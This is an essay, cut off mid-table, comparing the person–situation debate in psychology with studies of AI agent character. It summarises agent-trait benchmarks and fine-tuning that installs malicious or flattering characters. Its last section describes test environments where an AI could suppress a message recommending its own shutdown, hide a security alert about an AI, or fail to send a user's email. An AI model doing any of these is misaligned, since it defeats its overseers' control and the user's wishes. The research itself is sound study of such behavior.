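# Traits, Situations and If-Then Signatures in the Character of AI Agents

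## Traits, situations and what the dispute in psychology was about

The person–situation debate is a dispute in personality psychology over whether a person's lasting qualities or their immediate circumstances better predict their behavior. The dispute broke out in 1968 and occupied psychologists through the 1970s and early 1980s. Its evidence goes back to studies of schoolchildren in the 1920s. Most psychologists now accept that both persons and situations matter, but they still disagree about what form a person's consistency takes.

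The question now also applies to language models, which companies deploy to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The people who build, buy and regulate these systems want to predict how they will behave. They could use average scores for traits such as honesty and caution, or a description of how a system's behavior changes from one kind of situation to the next. Which measure is better depends on what sort of consistency the systems have.

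### Two kinds of consistency

A *trait* is a tendency that recurs across many situations and distinguishes one individual from another. Talkativeness is a trait only if some people talk more than others across many situations. A *situation* is the circumstances in which a behavior occurs. Researchers have usually defined situations by place and activity, such as a playground or an arithmetic test.

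*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes *cross-situational consistency* as a relatively constant ranking of individuals from one situation to another, so that those who show more of a behavior than others in the first situation also show more of it in the second. *Temporal stability* is the degree to which behavior in the same kind of situation repeats on a later occasion.

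Suppose Anna and Ben work in the same office and share a circle of friends. Every week, Anna arrives early for the Monday meeting and Ben arrives late. At dinners with their friends, Ben always arrives first and Anna arrives last. A colleague who had seen only the meetings, and concluded that Anna was the punctual one, would wrongly expect her to reach the dinners before Ben. Their punctuality has temporal stability, because each of them behaves the same way in a given setting every time, but it has no cross-situational consistency.

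People can be consistent in this sense and still act differently in different places. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by the personality psychologist David Funder, compares a party with a queue at the motor vehicle office. Almost everybody talks more at the party, but a trait psychologist expects that the most talkative guest will probably also be the most talkative person in the queue. It therefore counts against traits if people's ranking by talkativeness changes between the two places, but not if everyone talks less in the queue.

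Ordinary words for character imply both kinds of consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates this with temperance, using a definition by the philosopher John Doris. We expect a temperate person to show restraint at one restaurant meal after another, but also at home, alone, with friends, and with drink as well as food. Doris accepted that most people are stable within narrow settings, but he thought they lacked the wider consistency.

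### Honesty in schoolchildren

Gordon Allport, an American psychologist, did much to make the trait the basic unit of personality research. He had an assistant, Henry Odbert, count the words in an English dictionary that describe differences in personality, and Odbert found 17,953. Trait psychologists have used that number to argue that differences between people must be real and important enough to need naming, because languages develop words for what matters to their speakers. But *If Gordon Allport was right* recounts that Allport also held that personality depends on the situation and that different people interpret the same situation differently.

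Many people who used trait words assumed a simpler model, in which someone with more of a trait shows more of the matching behavior in every situation. American schools in the 1920s relied on this model. Teachers of "character education" tried to teach pupils honesty in the classroom, assuming they would then also be honest at home, at church and eventually in business.

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May of Teachers College, Columbia University, tested that assumption on an unusually large scale. Fairchild (2006), a doctoral thesis on their Character Education Inquiry, reports that 10,865 pupils took part in the studies of deceit, for about four hours each. The pupils came from 23 groups, which included village schools, expensive private schools, crowded city schools and an orphanage. Hartshorne and May generally put a child in a position where deceit was possible and apparently safe, and recorded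 what the child did.

The most dependable technique for detecting cheating began with an ordinary test, for example of word knowledge. The researchers collected the papers and secretly copied each child's answers. At a later session they returned the originals with an answer key, asked the children to mark their own work, and left them unsupervised. Any answer that differed from the copy was evidence of cheating. Other tests asked children to complete a puzzle with their eyes shut. In one version, with wooden blocks, the chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096. The researchers also gave children chances to cheat in athletic contests, party games and homework.

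The researchers measured lying by asking the children whether they had cheated. They measured stealing by giving each child a box of puzzles that also held a dime, which seemed to be part of a puzzle the child had not been asked to solve. The children returned the boxes to a large container at the front of the room. The researchers had numbered the boxes by seating plan, so they could tell who had kept the coin.

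The whole program used 33 behavioral tests of honesty, helpfulness and self-control, with children mostly between 8 and 16 years old. Croom (2014), in *Vindicating virtue*, puts the average correlation between any two tests at about .20. With a correlation that low, knowing that a child altered answers in one test only slightly improves a guess about the child's conduct in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty and deceit are specific to situations rather than unified traits. May had already told a conference in 1928 that habits "transfer only to situations that have elements in common."

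The finding is solid, but it is narrower than the claim that honesty does not exist. Hartshorne and May wrote that they had measured deception only in the types of situations they studied. The average correlation of .20 is above zero, and each correlation compares only two brief tests. A single act, such as leaving a dime in a box, is very little evidence of a child's general honesty.

Similar results appeared outside the classroom. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of extraversion in 51 boys at a summer camp, based on daily records of behavior in 21 situations, such as how much each boy talked at meals or played alone. Mischel (2004) recalls in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that the average correlation across situations was about .14, and that the shock eventually led Newcomb to leave personality psychology for social psychology.

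### Mischel's book and the correlation of .30

Findings like these accumulated for four decades without much effect on personality testing. Walter Mischel then reviewed them in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). The publisher of the reissued book describes it as the expression of a "paradigm crisis."

In the best-known passage of his book, Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for "the correlation between .20 and .30 which is found persistently" when researchers compare a trait score from a questionnaire with almost anything measured by other means. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, quotes the passage and notes that the psychologist Richard Nisbett later raised the supposed upper limit from .30 to .40. Mischel's coefficient relates a questionnaire score to behavior, whereas Hartshorne and May's relates behavior in one situation to behavior in another.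 Participants in the debate treated the two together because both were low.

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two measurements go together. At 0, one is useless for predicting the other. At +1, it predicts the other perfectly. To see what .30 amounts to, take 200 people who fill in a questionnaire on helpfulness and whom researchers then watch for a day. Split them into halves by their scores, and again by how much they helped. A standard conversion, which adds half the correlation to the 50 percent expected by chance, gives this result:

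| | More helpful half | Less helpful half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 high scorers | 65 | 35 |
| 100 low scorers | 35 | 65 |

At a correlation of .30, someone who used the questionnaire to predict who would help would be right 65 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. At .40, the figure would be 70. These figures overstate the questionnaire's accuracy a little because they treat people as either helpful or not. If both questionnaire scores and helpfulness vary by degree and follow bell curves, a correlation of .30 gives a high scorer about a 60 percent chance of being in the more helpful half. The questionnaire accounts for 9 percent (.30 squared) of the variance in helping, variance being the usual measure of how much people differ.

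That is useful to an employer choosing among hundreds of applicants, but not much help to anyone who wants to know what one person will do on one afternoon. Supporters of *situationism*, the view that behavior depends largely on the situation and that personality is relatively unimportant, took this to be a small amount. As W. W. Norton's chapter reconstructs their argument, they reasoned that personality can predict behavior only to a limited extent, that situations must therefore matter more, and that people who explain one another's conduct by character are making a basic mistake.

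The second step does not follow from the first, because whatever a trait score leaves unexplained may just as well be due to chance, poor measurement, or a response that this person has to this situation and others do not, as to the situation itself. Funder and Daniel Ozer therefore went back to some of the most famous experiments on situations and expressed their results as correlations. In one of these, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped and groaning in an alley. Croom reports that 63 percent of the students with time to spare offered help, compared with 10 percent of those in a great hurry. This large difference amounts to a correlation of −.39 between hurry and helping, about as strong as the "ceiling" for traits. A later review found that the typical effect in social psychology experiments was .21.

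Mischel said that people misread the book. He had argued that researchers were looking for consistency in the wrong place, but most personality psychologists thought he was trying to abolish their subject. His later study with Philip Peake helps explain why the low correlations had been so hard to believe. They repeatedly observed college students' conscientiousness in the classroom, the dormitory, the library and elsewhere. Behavior varied a good deal from one type of situation to another, but within a type it was stable over time. The students' beliefs about their own consistency were strongly related to how stable their behavior was over time, and unrelated to how much it varied across situations. People may notice that they are always early on Mondays, for example, and infer that they are punctual in general.

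Many psychologists had abandoned situationism by the 1980s, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy very few would now defend its original claims. Trait research mostly uses the *Big Five*, which rates each person on five scales: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These scores predict some important life outcomes as well as behavior in the laboratory. Funder cites this as one reason to think the debate over whether traits exist is finished.

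### What people report and what they do

Much of the dispute was about what should count as evidence. A *self-report* is what someone says about themselves, usually by rating statements such as "I keep my promises." Behavioral data are records of what someone did, such as the altered answer sheet or the missing dime. Mischel's low coefficient described the correlation between self-reports and behavior. As he acknowledged, correlations between one questionnaire and another are often much higher, but part of that agreement can come from the method, because the same person answered both, with the same self-image and the same habits in filling in forms. One such habit is a *response bias*, a tendency to favor one end of a scale, or one labeled option, regardless of the question.

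*Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which people's ratings of their own self-control correlated only .10 on average with their performance on laboratory tasks meant to draw on it. Researchers have attributed such low correlations to the tasks as well as the questionnaires. The tasks often give the same person different scores on different days, which limits how well any questionnaire can predict them. Self-reports are easy to collect and repeat, but they may be wrong about behavior. Observed behavior is closer to what people want to know about, but it is harder to collect, and a single instance is weak evidence of how someone usually behaves.

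### What an agent is, and what its character is

An AI *agent* is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it. The *model* is the trained network, a large set of numerical weights that turns text into more text. The *harness* is the software around the model, which supplies its instructions, tools, memory and control loop. In a typical loop, the model produces a command, and the harness runs it, for example in a web browser or on a file system, and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. The same model can repair software in one harness and answer complaints and issue refunds in another.

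The research group Forethought studies the consequences of advanced AI. Its essay *AI character is a big deal* defines character as a set of "stable behavioural dispositions" that shape, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant choices. An agent doesn't have to resemble a human to have a character in this sense, and even a system that rigidly followed a list of rules would have one. The definition covers the system prompt (the standing instructions that a harness gives the model) and any output filters as well as the model's weights, so two products built on the same model can differ in character. It also applies to several AIs that work together as one entity.

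"Stable" could mean stable over repetitions of one situation or stable across different situations, and this distinction was what divided the psychologists. It matters for predicting what an AI will do in rare cases. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI that manages logistics for a large company notices that someone is ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment from various suppliers, all to one address. If it was trained only to do its job, it does nothing, but if it was trained to be a good citizen, it alerts the authorities. Because such cases are rare, anyone who wants to predict the outcome must usually infer it from the agent's conduct in other, more ordinary situations. Inferences of this kind, from one situation to another, often failed with Hartshorne and May's pupils.

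An AI agent is in some ways far easier to study than a child. A child offered the same dime a second time would remember the first offer, but a tester can run a model through one scenario a thousand times, clearing its memory after each run, then change a single sentence of the instructions and run it a thousand times more. Testing temporal stability then largely means measuring how much separate runs of the same scenario differ.

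In other ways, an agent is a stranger subject than a person. A person has one life, remembers much of it, and partly chooses their situations, so some of the consistency we see in people may come from stable surroundings. A model has no single life history. Thousands of copies may be working at once in different harnesses, on tasks set by other people, and what one copy learns may never reach the others, so it isn't obvious which individual a trait score would describe. Researchers might describe their results as the agent's character whether they compared ten models in one harness or ran one model in ten harnesses, but only the first comparison measures differences between models.

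There are three views of an AI agent's character, each with a counterpart in the older dispute in psychology. On the trait view, an agent's character is the set of average levels of behavior that distinguish it from other agents, measured over enough occasions for chance and circumstance to cancel out. On the situational view, the instructions, tools, task and other parties around an agent determine most of what it does, and a description of the agent apart from them predicts little. On the if-then view, which Mischel and Shoda proposed for people, an agent's character is its stable pattern of responses to kinds of situations: if A, it does X; if B, it does Y.

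## The case for traits: agents differ in ways that recur across tasks

Trait psychologists answered Mischel's low correlations by pointing out that one act is a poor sample of how someone behaves, and that an average over many acts is a much better one. The best evidence that AI agents have traits rests on the same point.

### Why averages are steadier than single acts

In his 1979 reply, the American psychologist Seymour Epstein required a trait to be stable enough that we can say something useful about a person without specifying the situation. A single act cannot show whether a trait is that stable. A child who keeps a dime may be dishonest, but may also have misunderstood the puzzle or been unusually hungry that morning. Averaging over many acts, which psychologists call *aggregation*, largely cancels out such accidents and leaves whatever the child brings to every occasion.

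Charles Spearman and William Brown had separately published a formula for the gain from aggregation in 1910. If single acts correlate r with one another on average, then an average of k acts correlates with an average of k other acts by

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This figure is the *reliability* of the average. If each act has a variance of 1, we can divide that variance into a share r that is consistent across a person's acts and a share 1 − r that is specific to the occasion. When we add up k acts, the consistent part is the same in every act, so its variance grows to k²r. The occasion-specific parts are uncorrelated, so their variance grows only to k(1 − r). Reliability is the consistent part's share of the total variance. For 20 acts that correlate .20, the consistent part is 400 × .20 = 80 and the occasion-specific part is 20 × .80 = 16, so the reliability is 80/96, or .83.

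| Acts averaged | Reliability if single acts correlate .20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 |
| 10 | .71 |
| 20 | .83 |
| 50 | .93 |

Hartshorne and May's tests also correlated with one another at about .20, so averaging 20 such tests would have ranked the children in much the same order as averaging another 20.

Psychologists long believed that the Spearman–Brown formula held only for interchangeable items, such as equally hard questions on one subject. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that it also holds for large numbers of items drawn at random from a mixed pool, even if the items measure different things. The formula can be substantially wrong for short tests. The proof supports averaging very different acts, but a reliable average does not show that a single trait lies behind them. A pupil's average mark in algebra, music and running, for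 example, may be highly reliable without reflecting any single talent.

Aggregation also improves predictions of averages much more than predictions of single acts. The correlation between an average and one further act is the square root of the product of r and the average's reliability. For the average of 20 acts, the correlation is √(.20 × .83), or .41. Even an endless record of a child's behavior would raise it only to √.20, or .45. Mischel's observation about single acts therefore still holds, and Epstein explained why it is compatible with large and lasting differences between people.

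It also matters which situations the average covers. Even fifty Monday meetings would mislead Anna and Ben's colleague about how the two behave at dinner. An average over both meetings and dinners would be accurate, but it would give them roughly the same score and so hide the difference between them.

### A trait as a range of behavior

William Fleeson, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, proposed that a trait is a distribution of momentary *states*. On this view, an extravert acts in an outgoing way more often or more strongly than others, but still has plenty of quiet hours. A distribution fits the wide variation in single acts better than one fixed level of behavior does.

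Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, describes studies in which participants used handheld computers several times a day for a few weeks to rate how extraverted, conscientious and so on they were being, on a scale from 1 to 7. The typical person's behavior varied more from occasion to occasion than average behavior varied from person to person. Behavior varied about as much as emotions did. Yet people's averages in one week correlated around .9 with their averages in another. Gori, Dewey and colleagues (2022), in *How Stable, Really?*, quote a later analysis by Fleeson and Gallagher, who found that "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states."

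A made-up example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose Carla's extraversion averages 5 and Dan's averages 4, and both vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. At a random moment, Carla has about a 72 percent chance of being more outgoing than Dan. If each of them gives 35 independent ratings in a week, Carla's weekly average will be higher more than 99 times in 100. Her trait score is therefore of little use to someone planning a single dinner with her, but quite useful to someone who will share an office with her for a year.

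Part of the .9 correlation may reflect a stable self-image, since participants rated themselves, and part may come from having the same classes, jobs and friends in both weeks. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, which applies Fleeson's approach to character traits, notes that researchers still debate what such averages measure.

A distribution of states describes a person's behavior but doesn't explain it, so Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) added an explanatory part in *Whole trait theory*, in which social and cognitive mechanisms, such as a person's goals and interpretations of events, produce the states. This brings trait theory close to Mischel and Shoda, who also explained behavior by how people interpret situations. The remaining difference is partly about what to measure. Fleeson's descriptive account needs only the shape of the distribution, which can be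 identical for two people who are outgoing on quite different occasions.

For an AI agent, the distribution would cover its behavior over many runs. A tester can avoid both weaknesses of the human studies by recording what agents do instead of asking them, and by comparing agents on the same tasks.

### From 345,667 records to 79 features

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive search for traits in AI agents, follows this approach. The researchers collected 345,667 *trajectories* from 21 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A trajectory is the record of one run: the agent's messages and written reasoning, the commands it issued and the results it got back. The researchers sorted the tasks into 12 kinds, including software engineering, dialogue with users, web browsing, security and science.

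They discarded runs by models outside their target list, runs too short to analyze, and records that contained only a result. They required each model to have worked on at least two kinds of task, because checking whether a tendency recurs across tasks takes more than one. They took at most 30 runs from each combination of model, task and harness, which left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models in 50 harnesses. Benchmark runs are tests, and agents may behave differently on the work that customers give them, although the researchers describe their data as "in-the-wild".

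The researchers then turned each trajectory into 318 numerical *features*, of which 211 describe what an agent does. To obtain these, they had another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, label the activity in each of the 947,383 steps, using ten categories such as planning, reasoning, executing and reflecting. The features record how often each activity occurs, which activities occur together, which follow which, and whether they come early or late in a run. The other 107 features describe how an agent writes and come from LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns, negations and polite expressions.

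A direct comparison of models on these features would be unfair, because a model that worked mainly on security tasks will look different from one that mainly talked to users. The researchers therefore fitted an equation to each feature:

feature value = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

They then subtracted the estimated task and harness effects from every run. As with Funder's party and queue, this compares individuals within the same situation. The study's later figures therefore exclude any effect that a task or harness has on all models alike.

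Three filters then picked out the features that behave like traits.

*Stability* required a model to behave similarly across its runs on one kind of task. The researchers randomly split those runs in half, averaged each half, and correlated the two averages across all combinations of model and task. Because each average used only half the runs, they adjusted the correlation with the Spearman–Brown formula for k = 2.

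*Cross-task consistency* measured whether models kept roughly the same ranking from one task to another. For each pair of tasks, the researchers correlated the averages of the models that had done both, then averaged the correlations over all pairs.

*Discriminability* required models to differ enough from one another, measured as the share of the remaining variance that lies between models rather than between runs of the same model.

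| Filter | Minimum | Features left of 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | .70 | 179 |
| Cross-task consistency | .30 | 118 |
| Discriminability | .10 | 79 |

How often an agent writes "we" passed easily, with a stability of .99, a consistency of .71 and 49 percent of its variance lying between models. The amount of reasoning in the last third of a run only just passed, with a stability of .90, a consistency of .30 and 11 percent of its variance lying between models.

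### Six factors

Many of the 79 features overlap. For example, a model that plans often also tends to return to planning after each decision. *Factor analysis* finds sets of features that rise and fall together across models and summarizes each set as one score, called a *factor*. Zhao and colleagues found two factors among the features of action and four among the features of language, then named them. The models in the table come from OpenAI (GPT, o3 and o4-mini), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and several Chinese developers.

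| Factor | What a high scorer does | Examples of high scorers | Examples of low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Deliberate | Analyzes each result before acting on it | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B, MiniMax M2.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models, MiniMax M2.1 |
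| Responsible | Writes as if working alongside the reader ("we", "please") | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words like "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models score near the average |

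Some of these differences are large. The researchers scaled each factor so that the models average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. On planfulness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 1.98 and GPT-5.1 scores −2.65. Claude Sonnet 4.6 announces each move, while GPT-5.1 reads and executes with little or no stated plan.

To check that no single kind of task produced the factors, the researchers repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different kind each time. Planful and deliberate reappeared almost unchanged every time. Absolutist was the least dependable. It changed substantially without the software engineering tasks and had no counterpart without the dialogue tasks.

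Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice in the list of scores, once under its plain name and once with its release date, which allows a further check that the researchers do not discuss. If these are the same model, as the names suggest, the two entries are independent estimates of one character. On five factors the estimates are within about 0.7 of each other, a fairly small difference compared with the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1. On the absolutist factor they are 2.38 and −0.66, so the model is extreme by one estimate and below average by the other.

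The activity labels are another weak point. A person and GPT-OSS-120B labeled the same 56 steps, and their agreement beyond chance was only .30, where 1 is perfect. GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 steps and the person in 11. Models clearly differ on whatever the planful factor measures, since random labeling errors could not produce such stable scores, but a human reader might not call all of it planning. The language factors avoid this problem because counting words requires no judgment.

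Traits also changed from one generation of models to the next. Newer models tend to be more planful (a correlation of .42 with release date) and less "responsible" (−.68) and energetic (−.53). OpenAI's models mostly score low on planfulness, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are above average. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated four months apart, score 0.97 and −0.96. A trait score therefore describes a particular version of a model and may not apply to a newer one.

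The researchers suggest that developers now train models to carry out tasks tersely and according to a plan, at the expense of an older conversational style. Planfulness is also the only factor that correlates positively with task success (.38), which fits their explanation. But newer models are better at most things, so a correlation across models cannot show that planning caused the success.

### How much the filters prove

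This result is partly built into the filters, which kept only features that were stable, consistent across tasks and different between models. Any feature that passed was bound to look like a trait. The study shows that agents' behavior has some trait-like features, but not that most of their behavior is trait-like. Of the 318 features, 239 failed at least one filter.

A trait theorist can accept this. People who build personality questionnaires also drop items that don't fit, and a thermometer is no worse because its maker rejected liquids that expand unevenly. Epstein never claimed that every act expresses a trait. The filters could also have left no features, which would have seriously weakened the trait view. A stricter test would select features on 11 kinds of task and use them to predict how models rank on the twelfth. The 12 repetitions compare which features and factors emerge each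 time, but they don't make predictions for the task left out.

Even on the surviving features, agents vary a great deal from run to run. Differences between models always account for less than half of the remaining variance, and for the share of activity that goes into planning they account for 24 percent. Two runs of the same model therefore correlate about .24 on planning, after the effects of task and harness are removed. Fleeson's participants also varied more within themselves than between one another, and averaging over many observations gives a reliable measure in both cases. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average over 30 runs has a reliability of .90 for planning.

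The minimum of .30 for cross-task consistency is harder to defend. Zhao and colleagues chose it because correlations in research on human personality rarely go higher, so a feature that passes is at least as consistent as human traits usually are. But Mischel had cited correlations of that size as evidence against broad traits in people, so meeting the minimum cannot settle whether agents have them.

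A trait theorist would reply that .30 is only the minimum. The average over the 79 features is about .49, and the highest figure, for words about belonging with others, is .73. Even at .30, an average over 12 tasks would have a reliability of .84 and would correlate about .50 with a model's standing on a thirteenth task of the same sort. At .49, the reliability would be .92 and the correlation .67. A business that wants one model for a wide mix of work could find such an average useful.

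The comparison with people makes the agents look more consistent than they are, however. Hartshorne and May correlated one brief test with another, so chance variation lowered their correlations. Zhao and colleagues correlated averages over many runs, which had already removed most of that variation. All 79 features have stabilities of .85 or more. The rankings based on these averages still agree only moderately across tasks, so more runs of the same tasks would hardly help, because the models' order really does change from task to task. Epstein's argument that single acts are unreliable explains much of the inconsistency in schoolchildren, but little of what remains here. Averaging over tasks still yields a dependable score, but that score ignores the changes in order.

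### Style of work and moral conduct

The six factors mostly describe how agents work and write. None of them indicates whether an agent will lie to a user, cheat on a test or delete files without permission. The name "responsible" is especially misleading, since the factor reflects words such as "we" and "thanks", and a low score isn't evidence that an agent acts irresponsibly. The factors also barely correlate with the models' own answers to Big Five questionnaires. Someone who, like Forethought, cares about ethically significant choices can learn little directly from the factors.

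A trait theorist can reply that most benchmark tasks reward an agent for finishing and seldom tempt it to do wrong, so an analysis of them could hardly reveal a factor of honesty. Style also matters in practice, because an agent that states its next move at each step gives a supervisor more chance to intervene. Both points are fair, but they leave open whether honesty or restraint recurs across situations as the use of "we" does. Answering that requires tests that tempt agents to act dishonestly or without restraint.

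The Model Temperament Index (*MTI*; Jeong, 2026) measures four tendencies: how much a model's output changes with its surroundings, whether it follows instructions that conflict with its usual behavior, how much effort it spends on relationships, and how well it performs under stress. Jeong tested ten small models from six organizations. In the main test of compliance, a model took a position and then faced five rounds of pressure, which began with polite disagreement and ended with a challenge to its competence. Some models never changed their position, while others always did. Model size, which ranged from 1.7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), did not predict temperament, so the differences do not seem to come from general ability.

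These differences are larger and closer to conduct, but they support only fairly narrow traits. The models' willingness to obey formatting instructions had no correlation (.002) with their willingness to give up an opinion, although the index counts both as compliance. Jeong also reports that the four tendencies are largely independent, because their correlations across nine models were below .42. With so few models, even a correlation of .60 would not differ reliably from zero, so the independence is unproven. Jeong gave every model minimal instructions and set it to always choose its most likely next word. This made the comparison clean, but it is unknown whether the same models would rank in the same order in other harnesses.

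The correlations in the other two studies show that certain behaviors go together, but not why. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a different kind of evidence by changing a model's character on purpose. They argue that one internal cause can produce many behaviors at once. In their account, character is a *latent variable*, something nobody observes directly but that influences many things people do observe, and training can shift it.

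They tested this by *fine-tuning*, or further training, two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The training examples were ordinary questions about health, careers or car maintenance, with answers in one of three characters: malicious, flattering or prone to confidently making things up. For comparison, they trained other copies on answers that were merely wrong. A separate language model rated how strongly the trained models expressed each character, including on topics outside their training.

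The characters carried over to new topics, so a model that had learned to flatter people who asked about one topic also flattered people who asked about another. Flattery and invention carried over strongly, and malice more weakly. Models trained on malicious answers showed much more harmful intent than models trained on wrong answers, which showed almost none. Training on malicious answers barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while training on wrong answers lowered them. This suggests that training on malicious answers changed how the models tended to respond without noticeably reducing their knowledge.

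This is the most direct support for the claim that a broad disposition can exist inside a model, and the behaviors clearly matter morally. But the researchers used exaggerated characters, and every training example for a given character pushed in the same direction. They showed that training can install a broad trait, not that one exists in a model that a company has trained for ordinary use. The models also answered questions rather than acting through tools. Requests for advice about health, careers and cars differ in topic but are much the same kind of situation.

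## The case for situations: what surrounds an agent decides what it does

Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each task and harness before they looked for traits. Situationists think those effects matter more than the variation that remained. To predict whether an agent will leak a document or ignore an order, they would look first at its instructions, its tools and the people it works for, because they expect most models to do much the same thing in the same position.

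### Dimes, screams and electric shocks

The best-known evidence about people comes from experiments that changed a single circumstance. In 1972 the psychologists Isen and Levin put a dime in the coin return slot of a public telephone for some callers and left the slot empty for others. As each caller left the booth, an accomplice dropped a folder full of papers. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) reports that 14 of the 16 callers who found a dime helped pick up the papers, compared with 1 of the 25 who found nothing.

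The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two more experiments that situationists often cite. In one, from 1969, participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Seventy percent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7 percent of those who sat with a stranger who did nothing. In the other, Stanley Milgram's participants were told to give what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks to someone in another room. Under pressure from an authority figure, 65 percent continued to the highest level, long after the victim had demanded to be let out. But when two authority figures gave contradictory orders, participants stopped at once or one step later.

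*Situational strength* is the pressure a situation puts on everyone to behave the same way. Mischel, who did much to develop the idea in the 1970s, thought a situation was strong if everyone interpreted it alike, knew what behavior it called for, and had both the incentive and the skill to behave that way. Almost all drivers, daring or cautious, stop at a red light. At a yellow light, the daring ones speed up and the cautious ones brake. So a trait score can predict what drivers do at a yellow light but is useless at a red one.

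A harness can create a stronger situation than a traffic light. If it gives models no way to delete files, none will delete any. Someone who compared models only in that harness would find no differences between them and might wrongly conclude that they are all equally careful.

### Harman, Doris and local traits

Philosophers took up situationism in the late 1990s, after most psychologists had moved on. They criticized a view of virtue, going back to Aristotle, that good people reliably act well even under pressure. Gilbert Harman of Princeton University made the boldest claim, writing in the abstract of a 1999 article (reproduced on PhilArchive) that "there is no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense." A year later, he wanted people to "abandon all talk of virtue and character" (quoted in Croom).

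Doris left more room for character. He doubted broad traits such as compassion but accepted narrow, "local" ones. Someone might reliably help a stranger after finding a dime, for example, and reliably walk past otherwise. A review of his 2002 book, *Lack of Character*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a man who is honest at work but not elsewhere. Doris thought that one person often has both honest and dishonest dispositions, and that we rarely notice because we see even our friends in only a few settings. He also thought that the safest prediction of what anyone will do in a particular situation is usually what most other people would do.

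In *Skepticism about Character Traits*, Harman (2009) no longer thought that social psychology shows there are no character traits. He thought only that it should make us less confident that they obviously exist. He advised putting less effort into building character and more into arranging institutions so that people don't end up in situations where they will act badly. For an AI agent, that would mean putting less effort into training a trustworthy model and more into restricting its tools, writing better instructions and checking its work.

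### How large the effects are

Funder and Ozer converted the results of famous experiments, including the one with the hurried theology students, into correlations of around .40. Anyone who dismisses traits because their correlations are no higher than that should also dismiss these situations.

Some experiments show larger effects. If the groups in the scream experiment were of equal size, its result is equivalent to a correlation of about .65. The dime experiment gives about .85, which is suspiciously large for such a small cue. It had only 41 participants, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that attempts to replicate it ran into problems, although other studies have also found that good moods make people more helpful. The experiments with the most trivial cues matter most to the philosophers' argument, because it is not very surprising that people respond to a scream or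 an order. If one of these experiments fails to replicate, that weakens their argument more than it would weaken a psychologist's more modest claim that circumstances matter.

Laboratory studies of bystanders may also exaggerate how passive people are. In a 2019 study summarized in the encyclopedia, Philpot and colleagues watched 219 security camera recordings of public aggression in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander stepped in during 91 percent of the incidents. The average incident had about 16 bystanders, of whom about four intervened, so most individuals still stayed out.

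People differed even in the experiments with the strongest results. A third of Milgram's participants refused to go to the end, and a tenth of the most hurried theology students stopped to help. Those who gave in may also have had the relevant trait without acting on it. *Virtue, character and situation* argues that the experiments support local traits only if we treat a trait as a link between a stimulus and a response. If a trait is an inner inclination, a compassionate person may feel the pull to help and still obey. Piovarchy (2023), in *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations*, argues that stress, ambiguity and unfamiliarity can temporarily stop people from recognizing or acting on moral reasons, and that many of the experiments therefore don't test character at all.

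### Twelve changes to an agent's surroundings

Experimenters can vary an AI agent's surroundings far more thoroughly than a person's. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published the largest experiment of this kind, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). *Propensity Inference* measured the propensity of 23 models for "unsanctioned" behavior. A *propensity* is how likely a model is to do something it is able to do. Behavior is unsanctioned if the model, on its own initiative, violates norms or goes against what people intended.

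The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers built 11 environments, each with an opportunity to misbehave. In one, an assistant chose which messages a chief executive would see, and could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter could classify a security alert about an AI as spam. In a third, a user asked an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the assistant could fail to send it.

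The researchers then varied 12 factors. They called six of them strategic because theories of how goal-directed agents behave imply that these factors should matter to them. The other six served as a comparison.

| Factor | What the researchers varied | Effect on unsanctioned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategic* | | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the agent's instructions gave it a goal | Large |
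| Goal conflict | Whether the company's aims clashed with that goal | Large |
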